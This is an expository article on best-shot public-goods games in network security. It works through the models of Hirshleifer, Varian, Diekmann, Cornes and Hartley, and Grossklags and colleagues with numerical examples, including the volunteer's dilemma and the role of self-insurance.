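# Best-shot games in network security

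## Security as a public good, and three ways efforts combine

In a best-shot game, several parties can each contribute to something they all use, and only the largest contribution counts. Economists first used the idea for public goods such as missile defence. In network security, the parties are nodes (a firm, a household, a server), the contribution is money or work spent on defence, and a node is as safe as the best-defended node it can rely on. One strong defence protects every node that depends on it and a second adds nothing, so it is hard to predict which node will provide the first.

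Computers on a network affect one another's safety. A machine with good antivirus software is less likely to infect the machines it communicates with. A server that keeps its copy of a file through an attack keeps the file available to everyone else. *Modeling Internet Security Investments* (Pal and Hui, 2011) treats this as a positive externality, meaning a benefit to people who took no part in the transaction, in this case the network neighbours of whoever bought the firewall.

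Economists call a benefit a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. National defence is the textbook case. Public goods invite free riding, which means relying on protection that others provide. According to *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013), the usual result is too little investment overall. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) started from a puzzle that fits this pattern. Users said in surveys that they cared about security, and the tools were easy to get, yet most systems still lacked basic precautions such as patches or sound backups. Free riding is only one possible reason (patching is also tedious), but it is the one that game theory can analyse precisely.

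### Two firms on one network

Suppose two firms share a network. The chance of an attack in any year is p = 0.5, and a successful attack costs each firm L = $100,000, so each expects to lose pL = $50,000 if neither defends. Full defence costs a firm b = $30,000. Each firm's defence protects both firms from half of all attacks, so if both defend, no attack gets through.

The firms are the players. A player's effort is how much it defends, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and its payoff is what it has left after losses and defence spending. In this example it is simplest to look at costs, which each firm wants to keep low:

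| | Firm B defends | Firm B does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A defends** | A: $30,000; B: $30,000 | A: $55,000; B: $25,000 |
| **Firm A does not defend** | A: $25,000; B: $55,000 | A: $50,000; B: $50,000 |

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. If B defends, A pays $30,000 by defending and $25,000 by not defending. If B does not defend, A pays $55,000 by defending and $50,000 by not defending. Either way, A's best response is not to defend, and the same is true for B because it faces the same costs. When neither defends, no player gains by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In some games, players may also choose at random with set probabilities, and an equilibrium in which they do so is called a mixed equilibrium.

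The social optimum is the set of choices that maximises the sum of all payoffs. Here, that means both firms defend, at a total cost of $60,000 instead of $100,000. Each firm's defence costs $30,000 and saves the pair $50,000, but the firm that pays for it gets only $25,000 of that saving. According to *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, most studies of the subject detect under-investment by comparing the effort in a Nash equilibrium with the effort at the social optimum. The "price of anarchy" is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum, which is about 1.67 for the two firms.

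### Sum, minimum, maximum

The result depends on the assumption that each defence stops half of the attacks. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways efforts can combine and illustrates them with city walls. In the first, one wall defends the city, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. In the second, the wall varies in height, and the defence depends on its lowest point. In the third, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

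To write these down, let N be the number of players and e with a subscript the effort of each. Let H be the protection level, the chance that an attack fails. Grossklags and colleagues give every player an endowment and subtract the expected loss and the spending on defence. Their formula also has a term for self-insurance, which is spending that reduces a player's own loss after an attack, such as backups, and helps nobody else. Without that term, the cost to player i is

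cost of player i = pL(1 − H) + b·eᵢ

or in words, the expected loss pL times the chance that protection fails, plus the cost of the player's own effort. The player's payoff is the endowment minus this cost. The three rules differ only in what goes in for H:

| Rule | Protection level H | If one of the two firms defends fully and the other not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort (average version) | (e₁ + … + e_N) / N | H = 0.5; each firm expects to lose $25,000 |
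| Weakest link | min(e₁, …, e_N) | H = 0; each expects to lose $50,000 |
| Best shot | max(e₁, …, e_N) | H = 1; neither expects to lose anything |

The total-effort rule also has a sum version, in which Varian adds up the efforts and lets the chance of success rise with the total, with diminishing returns. Grossklags and colleagues divide the total by N to keep protection between 0 and 1. Dividing also makes the effect of one player's effort depend on the size of the group. A unit of effort adds one unit to the sum in a group of any size, but it raises the average by half a unit in a group of two and by only a hundredth in a group of a hundred. The average version suits an attacker who goes through a network machine by machine and wants most of them. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a building plan spread across a company's computers, which is worth far more to a thief if complete.

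Dividing the cost by pL gives (1 − H) + k·eᵢ, where the cost ratio k = b/(pL) is the cost of full protection divided by the expected loss it prevents. For the two firms, k is 0.6. A player with nobody else to rely on would buy full protection if k is below 1 and none if k is above 1. Since p, L and b affect the problem only through k, games with the same k, N and rule pose the same problem whether they involve thousands of dollars or millions.

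*Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) points out that a neighbour's investment in security can replace a player's own or make it more worthwhile. The rule for combining efforts determines which. Under the best-shot rule, efforts are strategic substitutes. The more others invest, the less a player gains from investing, and once somebody has invested fully there is nothing left to gain. Under the weakest-link rule, others' investment makes a player's own more worthwhile, because raising one stretch of wall is pointless while the next stretch is lower still. Under the total-effort rule, efforts are substitutes in Varian's sum version, where each further unit does less good, but not in the average version, where a player's full effort cuts its own expected loss by pL/N whatever the others do. This is why each of the two firms would have saved $25,000 in either column of the table.

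Grossklags and colleagues simplify further. Everyone faces the same unit cost of protection, one decision-maker acts for each player, and all players choose at the same time. The attacker is not a player, and the chance p does not depend on how well the network defends itself. These games therefore describe how defenders interact under a fixed threat.

### From dykes and missiles to computers

The best-shot rule comes from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what individuals supply, but Hirshleifer pointed to important cases where it is not. In one, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant of an imaginary low-lying island named Anarchia can build a dyke against the rising sea. The whole island floods once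 the water tops the lowest dyke, so the height of that dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

Hirshleifer's example of a best-shot game was missile defence. Several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves the city even if all the other shots miss.

In the missile example, "one success is enough" and "only the largest effort counts" are different claims. Suppose each of two batteries has a one-half chance of hitting the missile, independently of the other. Together they stop it three times in four, so the second battery adds protection. The maximum formula gives one half, as if the second battery added nothing. The formula is right if the batteries always succeed or fail together, for example because the same decoy would fool both, or if effort alone determines the outcome. Otherwise, it can understate the chance of success in any network where one surviving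 copy or one open route is enough.

Hirshleifer called a formula of this kind a social composition function. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to one of the original diagrams, Hirshleifer (1985) also showed how to move between the cases by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplying each by a weight, and adding the results. If every weight is one, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, the result is the weakest link. The correction dealt with the range between those two, but the same method gives the best shot when all the weight is on the largest contribution. Most real defences probably lie between these cases, and Varian also remarked that many systems mix the three.

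Hirshleifer (1983) concluded that when provision is voluntary, the usual shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. There are intuitive arguments for and against the best-shot claim. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, where one successful interception protects every country. A rich country with a lot to lose might deflect it alone, which makes provision more likely than for a good that needs every country to contribute. But that possibility also gives every other country a good reason to wait.

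Brooks pointed out that an islander's safety need not depend on the lowest dyke, because the islander can build a wall around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island split between two owners, one owner can enclose their half by building along three sides, and the other then needs only two more. That makes five lengths of dyke, where four around the coast would have protected both, so acting alone is wasteful but possible. A firm on a shared network can do something similar by putting a second firewall around its own machines, so whether such a rule holds depends partly on what the players can build.

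Economists applied Hirshleifer's rules to military alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and Sandler (2006) showed that different rules can have profoundly different policy implications there. Varian applied the three rules to teams of programmers and system administrators whose combined effort determines whether a computer system works. The relative wealth of members matters a good deal in work on alliances, but Varian thought it secondary for computer systems, where the main considerations are the cost of effort, the value of a working system and the probability of failure. Varian's agents may differ in both cost and value, and in the two-agent game one of them generally does all the work under both the total-effort and best-shot rules. Grossklags and colleagues gave all players the same costs, extended the game to N players and added self-insurance.

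### The strongest node anywhere, or the strongest neighbour

In Hirshleifer's missile story, a hit by any battery saves the whole city, wherever that battery stands relative to the others, so the story has no network. Grossklags and colleagues keep this feature by having all players share a single protection level. This is the network-wide version of the best-shot game, in which the strongest node anywhere protects everyone.

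Economists who study networks use the same name for a different game. In *Network Games*, Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) let each agent either act, at a cost c between 0 and 1, or do nothing. An agent receives a benefit of 1 only if it or at least one of its neighbours acts. In this neighbour-only version, the protection of node i is the larger of its own effort and the highest effort among its neighbours, so protection can differ between nodes.

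Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour note in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (2010) that Hirshleifer's original game had no network. They suggest the example of towns deciding whether to pay for a fire brigade. A town can rely on a brigade in the next town, but not on one at the far end of the region.

The two versions can give very different results in a star-shaped network, such as one where a hub links to six outer nodes that have no links among themselves. If only the hub defends, all seven nodes are safe in both versions. If only one outer node defends, all seven are still safe in the network-wide version, but only that node and the hub are safe in the neighbour-only version. The two versions are guaranteed to give the same result only when every node is linked to every other.

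Recent theoretical work has kept to the neighbour-only game with all-or-nothing effort. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) both use it on directed networks, where one node may benefit from another without benefiting it in return. The cost c in *Network Games* and the price in the 2026 paper are both the cost ratio k, because both express the cost of acting relative to a benefit of 1.

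The network-wide and neighbour-only versions are easy to confuse. Pal and Hui introduce the best-shot case as one where a user's security depends on "the strength of the strongest node/s in the network", and their examples are censorship-resistant networks and Internet backbone routes. In their model, however, security depends on "the most robust node/s amongst its neighbors". Their main result, that users with more neighbours invest less and do better, can hold only in the neighbour-only version, because the number of neighbours does not affect anyone's protection in the network-wide version. Their censorship example belongs to the network-wide version, because a file that survives on one server remains available to everyone who can reach that server, however many links away they are.

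## Who defends when everyone shares one level of protection

Neither of the two firms on the shared network defended under the total-effort rule. Under the network-wide best-shot rule, one firm's full defence protects both completely. If firm B defends, firm A is safe and should spend nothing. If B does not defend, A should spend $30,000 on defence to avoid an expected loss of $50,000 a year. B faces the same choice, so one of them should defend, but each would prefer it to be the other.

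### One defender and N candidates

Suppose N identical players each defend fully or not at all, with costs measured in units of the expected loss pL. A player who defends pays the cost ratio k, whatever the others do. A player who does not defend pays 0 if somebody else defends and 1 if nobody does. Nobody defends if k is above 1, so the interesting case is k below 1.

The game has N pure equilibria (those in which nobody chooses at random), one for each player who could be the only defender. If nobody defends, any player can cut its cost from 1 to k by defending. If two or more defend, any one of them can cut its cost from k to 0 by stopping. If exactly one defends, stopping would raise that player's cost from k to 1, and defending would raise anyone else's from 0 to k, so nobody wants to change. Allowing partial effort would not add any pure equilibria, as long as every unit of effort costs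 the same. A lone defender saves more than it spends on each unit up to full effort, and a smaller effort by anyone else adds no protection.

A best-shot game has one defender regardless of group size. Size matters under the average version of the total-effort rule, because one player's full effort lowers its own expected loss by only 1/N. With k = 0.4, both members of a pair would defend, but nobody would in a group of three or more.

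In each pure equilibrium, one player defends and the whole network is fully protected, but the game does not determine which player that is. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, describes this as a bargaining problem, because each player prefers the equilibria in which somebody else defends. If the players are identical and cannot communicate, it is also hard to see how they would settle into different roles.

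They might all choose at random instead. Let q be the probability that a player stays undefended. A player who defends pays k. A player who does not defend pays 1 if all N − 1 others also stay undefended, which happens with probability q^(N−1), and otherwise pays nothing. A player will randomise only if the two options cost the same on average, so

q^(N−1) = k, which gives q = k^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody at all defends is then

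q^N = k^(N/(N−1))

This is the only mixed equilibrium in which all N players use the same probability and each might defend. For k = 0.4 it gives:

| Number of players | Chance that a given player defends | Nobody defends | Exactly one defends | Two or more defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 40% | 37% | 24% |

So a larger group is less safe. For any one player, the chance that all the others stay undefended must equal k, whatever the group's size, or nobody would be willing to randomise. The network goes undefended when that happens and the remaining player also does nothing. That player defends 60% of the time in a pair but almost never in a group of a hundred, so in the larger group the chance that nobody defends is close to k.

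Gambling also leaves each player no better off than defending for certain, since the expected cost is k either way. According to Raub, a theory of rational play that John Harsanyi published in 1977 therefore recommends that everyone defend, because the equilibrium offers no player more than they can guarantee for themselves. But any player who expects the others to follow this advice can save k by ignoring it.

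In other mixed equilibria, some players randomise and the rest never defend. The players who never defend have no reason to change, because the chance that nobody defends is below k. Any set of two or more players can be the ones who randomise, so a group of ten has 1,013 mixed equilibria in addition to its ten pure ones. If only two of the ten randomise, the network goes undefended 16% of the time, compared with 36% when all ten do. A network of ten can therefore become safer if eight of its members make it clear that they will never defend it.

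### The volunteer's dilemma

Social scientists call the all-or-nothing game the volunteer's dilemma, a name given to it by the sociologist Diekmann. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed a good that one volunteer can provide for a whole group. Everyone gains U if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses K, so the cost ratio k is K/U. Diekmann connected the game with "diffusion of responsibility", a term from psychological research on why bystanders at an emergency may fail to help when others are present. The paper concluded that there is a definite answer to how a rational player should act only if the players can communicate freely.

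Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a driver who passes a broken traffic signal and wonders whether to phone the authorities. One call is enough, and hundreds of other drivers could make it. A programmer who finds a flaw in widely used software is in much the same position. Bergstrom and colleagues trace the worry about large groups to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of supplying the best amount of a collective good.

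A larger group has more potential volunteers, but each is less likely to act. In the mixed equilibrium the second effect is stronger, so the chance that anyone volunteers falls as the group grows. Raub notes that individuals in experiments often do volunteer less in larger groups, but that the results do not support the predicted fall in the group's chance of getting a volunteer.

One possible explanation is that some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that a significant minority of such people could let large groups avoid the problem, and they mention the more than 12,000 programmers who have worked unpaid on the Linux operating system.

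This minority affects safety only if it is large enough. Suppose each player has a 5% chance of being an enthusiast who defends whatever the others do, and k is still 0.4. In a group of ten, the enthusiasts make no difference to safety. Each player's overall probability of defending must be 9.7% in equilibrium, so the ordinary players cut back until the total, including enthusiasts, is 9.7%. In groups of 19 or more, the required probability is below 5%. The ordinary players then stop defending, and from that point the network gets safer as it grows. With 100 players, the chance that nobody defends is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

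*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) finds a similar reversal under a different assumption, that the cost of volunteering falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. If the initial cost is low enough, a larger group may be more likely to get the good. This assumption might fit firms that pool their work on a shared defence, but it would not fit firms that each buy their own firewall.

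### Why the best-placed defender may defend least

Real firms differ in how much defence costs them and how much they could lose. If each player i has its own cost ratio kᵢ below 1, the N pure equilibria still exist, because the argument for them doesn't depend on the players being identical. The mixed equilibrium, however, changes in a strange way.

For player i to be willing to randomise, the chance that all the others stay undefended must equal kᵢ. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, solves these N conditions together. In the notation used here, the probability that player i stays undefended is

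qᵢ = (k₁ · k₂ · … · k_N)^(1/(N−1)) / kᵢ

With two players, each player's probability of staying undefended equals the other player's cost ratio. If defence is cheap for firm A (k = 0.2) and expensive for firm B (k = 0.8), A stays undefended 80% of the time and B only 20%. This is because A has so much to gain from defending that it will risk staying undefended only if B is very likely to defend, whereas B will take that risk even if A rarely defends.

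Diekmann calls the result paradoxical and illustrates it with three bystanders who see somebody drowning in a lake. If only one can swim, the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer in the mixed equilibrium. Diekmann thought it much more realistic that everyone would see the swimmer as the obvious candidate, as Thomas Schelling's theory of tacit coordination would predict. A formal theory of equilibrium selection by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten also picks the equilibrium in which the player with the lowest cost volunteers. In Diekmann's experiment with students at the University of Mannheim, the results for two players fitted these two theories better than the mixed equilibrium.

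Sometimes the mixed equilibrium ceases to exist, so no theory of selection is needed to rule it out. Suppose one firm has a cost ratio of 0.4 and four others have 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, the low-cost firm defends less than 1% of the time and each of the others about 20%. If a fifth high-cost firm joins, also with a ratio of 0.5, the formula gives the low-cost firm a probability above 1 of staying undefended, so the mixed equilibrium no longer exists. If the five high-cost firms all behave alike, the only remaining equilibrium has the low-cost firm defending for certain. The extra member then makes the network safer, provided that firms in the same position act in the same way.

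### Varian's model of partial effort

When defence is all or nothing, there is no question of how much to buy. Varian lets two agents choose any amount of effort x. Agent i gets a value vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

vᵢ · P(F) − cᵢ · xᵢ

where F is the combined effort and P(F), the chance that the system works, rises with F at a diminishing rate.

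In the sum version of the total-effort rule, F = x₁ + x₂. Agent i gains from adding effort until the slope of P falls to cᵢ/vᵢ, where the extra value equals the extra cost. Each agent therefore has a target for the total, and its best response is to add whatever effort is still needed to reach that target, given what the other supplies. The agent with the higher benefit-cost ratio v/c has the higher target.

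Suppose firm B has the higher target. Whatever A supplies, B adds enough to reach B's own target, which is above A's. A therefore does better by supplying less, until it supplies nothing. In the only equilibrium, B supplies all the protection and A free rides. If the two ratios are equal, the firms have the same target and can split the supply in any way.

Suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), effort costs 1 per unit, and a working system is worth 8 to A and 10 to B. The slope of P is e^(−F), so a firm that values the system at v wants a total effort of ln v, which is 2.08 for A and 2.30 for B. At that total, the probability of failure is 1/v, or 12.5% for A and 10% for B. If A supplied 2.08, B would add 0.22, because raising the chance of success from 87.5% to 90% is worth 0.25 to B. A could then supply 0.22 less and still have the total it wants. These adjustments continue until B supplies all 2.30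 and A supplies nothing.

Varian uses this result to argue that systems become more reliable as the number of agents increases, if the agents value the system equally but differ in cost. Reliability depends on the lowest cost in the group, and a larger group is likely to include somebody with a lower one. If every agent values the system at 1 and unit costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of failure in this example equals the lowest cost, which averages 1/3 with two agents and 1/11 with ten. In the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, where nobody can count on any particular player, reliability instead falls as the group grows.

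### Is best shot equivalent to total effort?

Varian covers the best-shot case in two sentences, saying that it is equivalent to the total-effort case and that obviously only the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute.

Part of this is right. If neither firm randomises, the two will never both contribute, since the smaller effort does nothing. It is also an equilibrium for B alone to supply 2.30. But there is another equilibrium, in which A alone supplies 2.08:

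| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone supplies 2.30 | 7.20 | 6.70 | 90% |
| A alone supplies 2.08 | 4.92 | 8.75 | 87.5% |

In the second row, A supplies 2.08 and B supplies nothing. Given B's choice, 2.08 is the best amount for A, and supplying nothing would leave A with a payoff of zero. B would prefer a protection level of 2.30. Under the total-effort rule it could add the missing 0.22, but under the best-shot rule only the largest effort counts, so B would have to supply the whole 2.30. That would raise its benefit by 0.25 but reduce its payoff from 8.75 to 6.70, so B supplies nothing even though it values the system more than A does.

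This equilibrium can survive a much larger difference between the firms. If A's value is v, A alone supplies ln v and the system fails with probability 1/v, so B gets 10(1 − 1/v) by free riding. B gets 9 − 2.30 = 6.70 by paying for its own defence. Free riding is at least as good if

10(1 − 1/v) ≥ 6.70, or v ≥ 3.03

If A's value falls below about 3.03, B prefers to take over, and the only equilibrium is the one in which B defends. Just above that value, B can still leave the defense to A in equilibrium, and the system then fails about one time in three, although B would limit failures to one in ten if it were alone.

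As the stakes rise, the firm left to defend can be smaller relative to the largest one. If B's value is 100 instead of 10, the cut-off for A is 17.8, and if B's value is 1,000, the cut-off is about 126. Varian's statement holds only when one agent's benefit-cost ratio is far enough above the other's.

Which of the two rules applies can depend on how defences fail. With the function used here, the chance of failure under the total-effort rule is e^(−(x₁+x₂)), which equals e^(−x₁) multiplied by e^(−x₂), the chance that two defences both fail if they fail independently. The total-effort rule therefore suits two firms that rely on unrelated security products, and Varian's result can be used to predict which will defend. When defences fail together, like the missile batteries fooled by the same decoy, the maximum is the better fit, and the model doesn't determine who will defend.

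Players can also randomise over how much effort to supply. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the “best shot”*, show that when identical players know each other's costs, any number of them may be active in an equilibrium of this kind. With more active players, each tends to supply less effort and the level of the good tends to be lower. In Varian's model with the same function P, unit costs of 1 and a value of 10 for every player, the system would fail 10% of the time with one known defender. If all the players randomise, it fails 19% of the time with two players, 30% with ten and 33% with a hundred. Larger groups can therefore be less well protected even when effort is not all-or-nothing.

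### What Cornes and Hartley prove

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, give a general test for who can be the defender when any number of players choose their effort without randomising. Each player has a preferred level, which it would supply if it were alone, and an indifference level, the amount of protection from somebody else that makes free riding exactly as good as supplying its own preferred level. A player can be the sole contributor if its preferred level is at least as high as the highest indifference level in the group. Under standard assumptions about preferences, each player who passes this test is the sole contributor in exactly one equilibrium, and there are no other equilibria.

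In the example with values of 8 and 10, the preferred levels are 2.08 for A and 2.30 for B, and the indifference levels are 0.95 and 1.11. Each firm's preferred level is above the other's indifference level, so either firm can be the only defender, which gives the two equilibria in the table. If two more firms with values of 5 and 2 join, the highest indifference level is still B's 1.11. The firm with a value of 5 would supply 1.61 alone, so there is a third equilibrium in which it defends. The firm with a value of 2 would supply only 0.69, so B would still choose to supply its own protection.

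In Cornes and Hartley's own example, two players each divide an income between private spending and a best-shot good. Each player's payoff is its private spending multiplied by the level of the good. A sole contributor contributes half of its income. If neither player has more than twice the other's income, either can be the sole contributor. Otherwise, the richer one must be.

The player who expects to contribute can therefore make both players better off by giving the other some of its income. If both incomes are 8, the contributor gives 4 and has a payoff of 4 × 4 = 16, while the free rider gets 8 × 4 = 32. If the expected contributor first transfers 4 to the other player, the incomes become 4 and 12. Only the richer player can then be the contributor, and it gives 6. The payoff of the player who made the transfer rises to 4 × 6 = 24, and the other player's rises to 6 × 6 = 36. The players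 also no longer have to work out who will contribute.

The bargain depends on richer players wanting more of the good. In Varian's model, money enters the payoff directly, so a gift of cash would not change how much effort either firm wants to supply. That may describe large companies setting a security budget fairly well, but Cornes and Hartley's model seems to fit a small firm that cannot afford a defence it badly wants better.

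Cornes and Hartley also examine rules that are only roughly best-shot. Their general formula raises each contribution to the power ρ, adds the results and takes the ρ-th root. This gives the ordinary sum when ρ is 1 and approaches the largest contribution as ρ grows. Two contributions of 1, for example, give 2 when ρ is 1, 1.41 when ρ is 2 and 1.07 when ρ is 10. For the type of preferences in the income example, they prove that above some finite ρ the equilibria are exactly those of the best-shot game, except for ties in which a player is indifferent between contributing and free riding. A second defence can therefore add a little protection without changing who defends.

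For somewhat lower values of ρ, several players may contribute in the same equilibrium. Any smaller group of them can then be the only contributors in another equilibrium, where the level of the good is higher. For example, if three firms share the defence in one equilibrium, there is another in which one of them defends alone and everyone is better protected.

### Taking turns

In all of these games, the players choose at the same time. If they instead choose one after another and can see what earlier players did, the last player in the all-or-nothing game will defend if nobody else has, because k is below 1. Everyone before that player knows this and does nothing, so the network always has one defender. When ten players randomize their choices simultaneously with k = 0.4, the network is undefended 36% of the time.

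Varian analyses turn-taking with two agents and partial effort, beginning with the total-effort rule. If B, with its value of 10, moves first and supplies nothing, A supplies 2.08. B's payoff is then 8.75, compared with 6.70 if it supplies the effort itself, so B free rides. This could not happen when they chose simultaneously, because B would always have wanted to add to A's effort, but moving first lets B commit to supplying nothing. If A moves first, it also supplies nothing, and B then supplies 2.30.

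The agent who moves first thus chooses between two outcomes, and moving first is never a disadvantage. Varian shows that under the total-effort rule, reliability is no higher when agents move in sequence than when they move simultaneously. Security is highest when the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio moves first. The order makes no difference if the agents' values are far enough apart. If A's value is below 3.03, B will defend even when it moves first, because it does better by paying for its own defence than by free riding on A.

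Varian states that the best-shot case is again the same, and here he is right for two agents, since each order of moves leads to the same contributor and the same effort under both rules. The effect on safety differs, though, because simultaneous choice gives different results under the two rules. Under the total-effort rule, the firms would have reached 90% reliability by choosing simultaneously, so taking turns can only leave it unchanged or reduce it. Under the best-shot rule, simultaneous choice might have left A in charge at 87.5%, or led both firms to gamble. Letting A move first prevents both outcomes, and B supplies an effort of 2.30.

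This works only if B believes that A will not change its mind. A firm that lets its security contract lapse can usually buy another one next month, so its refusal to defend may not be convincing. People may also not exploit the first move as the theory predicts. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) ran a two-person experiment on the total-effort game. In one version, contributions were lower overall when the players took turns, as predicted, but the first movers did not get the predicted advantage.

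## What changes when defenders can insure themselves

So far, a player whom nobody else protected could only pay for a defence or risk a loss. *Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags and colleagues, also lets players insure themselves, which reduces the damage a successful attack does to them. This option limits what anyone will pay to defend the network under the best-shot rule, and can leave a whole network undefended under the total-effort rule even when defence is cheap.

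### Protection and self-insurance

The new option is self-insurance, which means reducing the damage from a successful attack, for example by keeping backups. It involves no insurance company. Some measures, such as disconnecting a computer from the network, both reduce the damage and make an attack less likely to succeed.

Each player i chooses a protection level eᵢ and a self-insurance level sᵢ, both between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

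Uᵢ = M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − b·eᵢ − c·sᵢ

where M is the endowment, H is the protection level of the network, b is the cost of full protection and c is the cost of full self-insurance. A player with full self-insurance loses nothing even if every attack succeeds.

Every unit of self-insurance costs the same and saves the same, so a player who wants any of it wants all of it. The same reasoning rules out partial protection under both rules, apart from ties. Buying both makes no sense either, because a fully insured player has no remaining loss for protection to reduce. That leaves three choices, with these expected costs:

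| Choice | Total effort (average version), where the others' efforts add up to T | Best shot, where the highest effort among the others is m |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | pL(1 − T/N) | pL(1 − m) |
| Protect fully | b + pL(1 − (T + 1)/N) | b |
| Insure fully | c | c |

### Ten firms under the total-effort rule

Suppose ten firms share a network. Each expects to lose pL = $50,000 if it does nothing and nobody protects. Full protection costs b = $20,000 and full self-insurance costs c = $30,000.

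Under the average version of the total-effort rule, a firm that protects pays 20 but lowers its own expected loss by only pL/N = 5, so no firm protects, whatever the others do. Protection can be worthwhile only if pL is greater than bN, which is 200 here. Without protection, each firm faces an expected loss of 50 and can avoid it by self-insuring for 30, so the only equilibrium is for all ten to self-insure. If self-insurance cost more than 50, they would all do nothing.

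Even when pL is greater than bN, the firms may not protect. Suppose the cost of protection drops to 4. Without self-insurance, every firm would protect, because it would save 5 by spending 4. Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues (2010), in *Are Security Experts Useful?*, first analyse the game without self-insurance and point out that a player can then decide without considering the others' choices. Once self-insurance is available, a firm's best choice depends on what the others do. If it protects alone, it pays 4 and still expects to lose 45, for a total of 49, so it prefers to insure for 30. If all the others protect, it pays only 4 by joining them.

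A firm with pL greater than bN prefers protection to self-insurance when

T > N − 1 − N(c − b)/pL

which is 3.8 in this example. So a firm protects if at least four of the other nine do, and otherwise it insures. There are two pure equilibria: all ten protect, at a cost of 4 each, or all ten insure, at a cost of 30 each. According to the proof that Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) give in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, the levels at which the players start determine which one they reach.

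Self-insurance therefore makes the average version behave somewhat like the weakest-link rule, because a firm now needs some confidence that the others will protect before it does so itself. The bad equilibrium disappears only if self-insurance costs more than b + pL(N − 1)/N, which is 49 here, almost the entire expected loss.

### The same ten firms under the best-shot rule

With the cost of protection back at 20, the ten equilibria with one defender and nine free riders remain equilibria when players can insure. The defender pays 20 for protection. If it stopped, it would expect to lose 50 without insurance or pay 30 to insure, so it keeps protecting. The other nine are safe and pay nothing.

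All ten firms insuring is not an equilibrium, because any firm could drop its self-insurance and protect itself for 20 instead of 30. Johnson and colleagues explain in their appendix that nobody will insure when protection is the cheaper way to get the same individual result. The mixed equilibrium from the previous section, with k again 0.4, also remains an equilibrium, because each firm's expected cost in it is 20 and insuring would cost 30.

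If protection costs 40, the defender can save 10 by insuring for 30 instead. The other nine firms would be in the same position, so nobody protects and all ten insure. They spend 300 in total, although 40 would have protected everyone. Without self-insurance, one firm would have been willing to defend, since 40 is less than the expected loss of 50.

In a pure equilibrium, somebody defends if b is below both pL and c, everyone insures if c is below both b and pL, and nobody does either if pL is the lowest of the three. None of these conditions involves N, so the most a firm will pay for protection is the lower of pL and c, whatever the size of the network.

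The model probably overstates how easily backups can replace protection, because restoring deleted files doesn't stop a thief from using stolen copies. If spending 30 on self-insurance removed only four-fifths of the loss, an insured firm would still expect to lose 10, for a total cost of 40. One firm would then defend the network whenever protection cost less than 40.

Grossklags and colleagues also assume that players are risk-neutral, so a certain loss of 50 is as bad as an even chance of losing 100. In *Security Games with Market Insurance*, Johnson, Böhme and Grossklags (2011) drop this assumption for the weakest-link game. Risk-averse players then buy some self-insurance even when it costs more than the average loss it prevents, and everyone doing nothing is no longer an equilibrium. In the best-shot example with b = 20, risk aversion would not remove the equilibria with one defender,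 because full protection costs the defender less on average than either alternative and leaves no risk.

### Is there really no protection equilibrium?

Grossklags and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the best-shot game, writing that "there is no protection equilibrium in this game", even when b is below both c and pL. They reason that once one player protects, all the others want to free ride, but if everybody free rides, everybody wants to protect. Players who move at the same time will therefore switch between protecting and free riding forever.

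Suppose the ten firms start with no protection, and in each round they all respond to what the others did in the round before. In the first round, each firm sees no defenders and pays 20 to protect itself. In the second, each sees nine other defenders and stops. In the third, they all protect again, so the number of defenders keeps alternating between ten and zero and is never one.

This argument shows that identical firms will keep changing their choices forever if they start in the same position and adjust simultaneously. There is also no pure equilibrium in which every firm protects, since any of them could save 20 by stopping. But the ten equilibria with a single defender still exist, because in each of them no firm gains by changing only its own choice.

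With two players, the switching implies that such equilibria exist. The players switch because protecting is the best response to a player who does nothing, and doing nothing is the best response to a player who protects. If one protects and the other does nothing, both are making their best response. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) find the same pattern in two-player games with many possible actions and randomly drawn payoffs, where both players' incentives follow a single common function. Simultaneous best responses in these games usually end in a two-step cycle, and combining one player's action from the first step with the other player's action from the second gives a Nash equilibrium.

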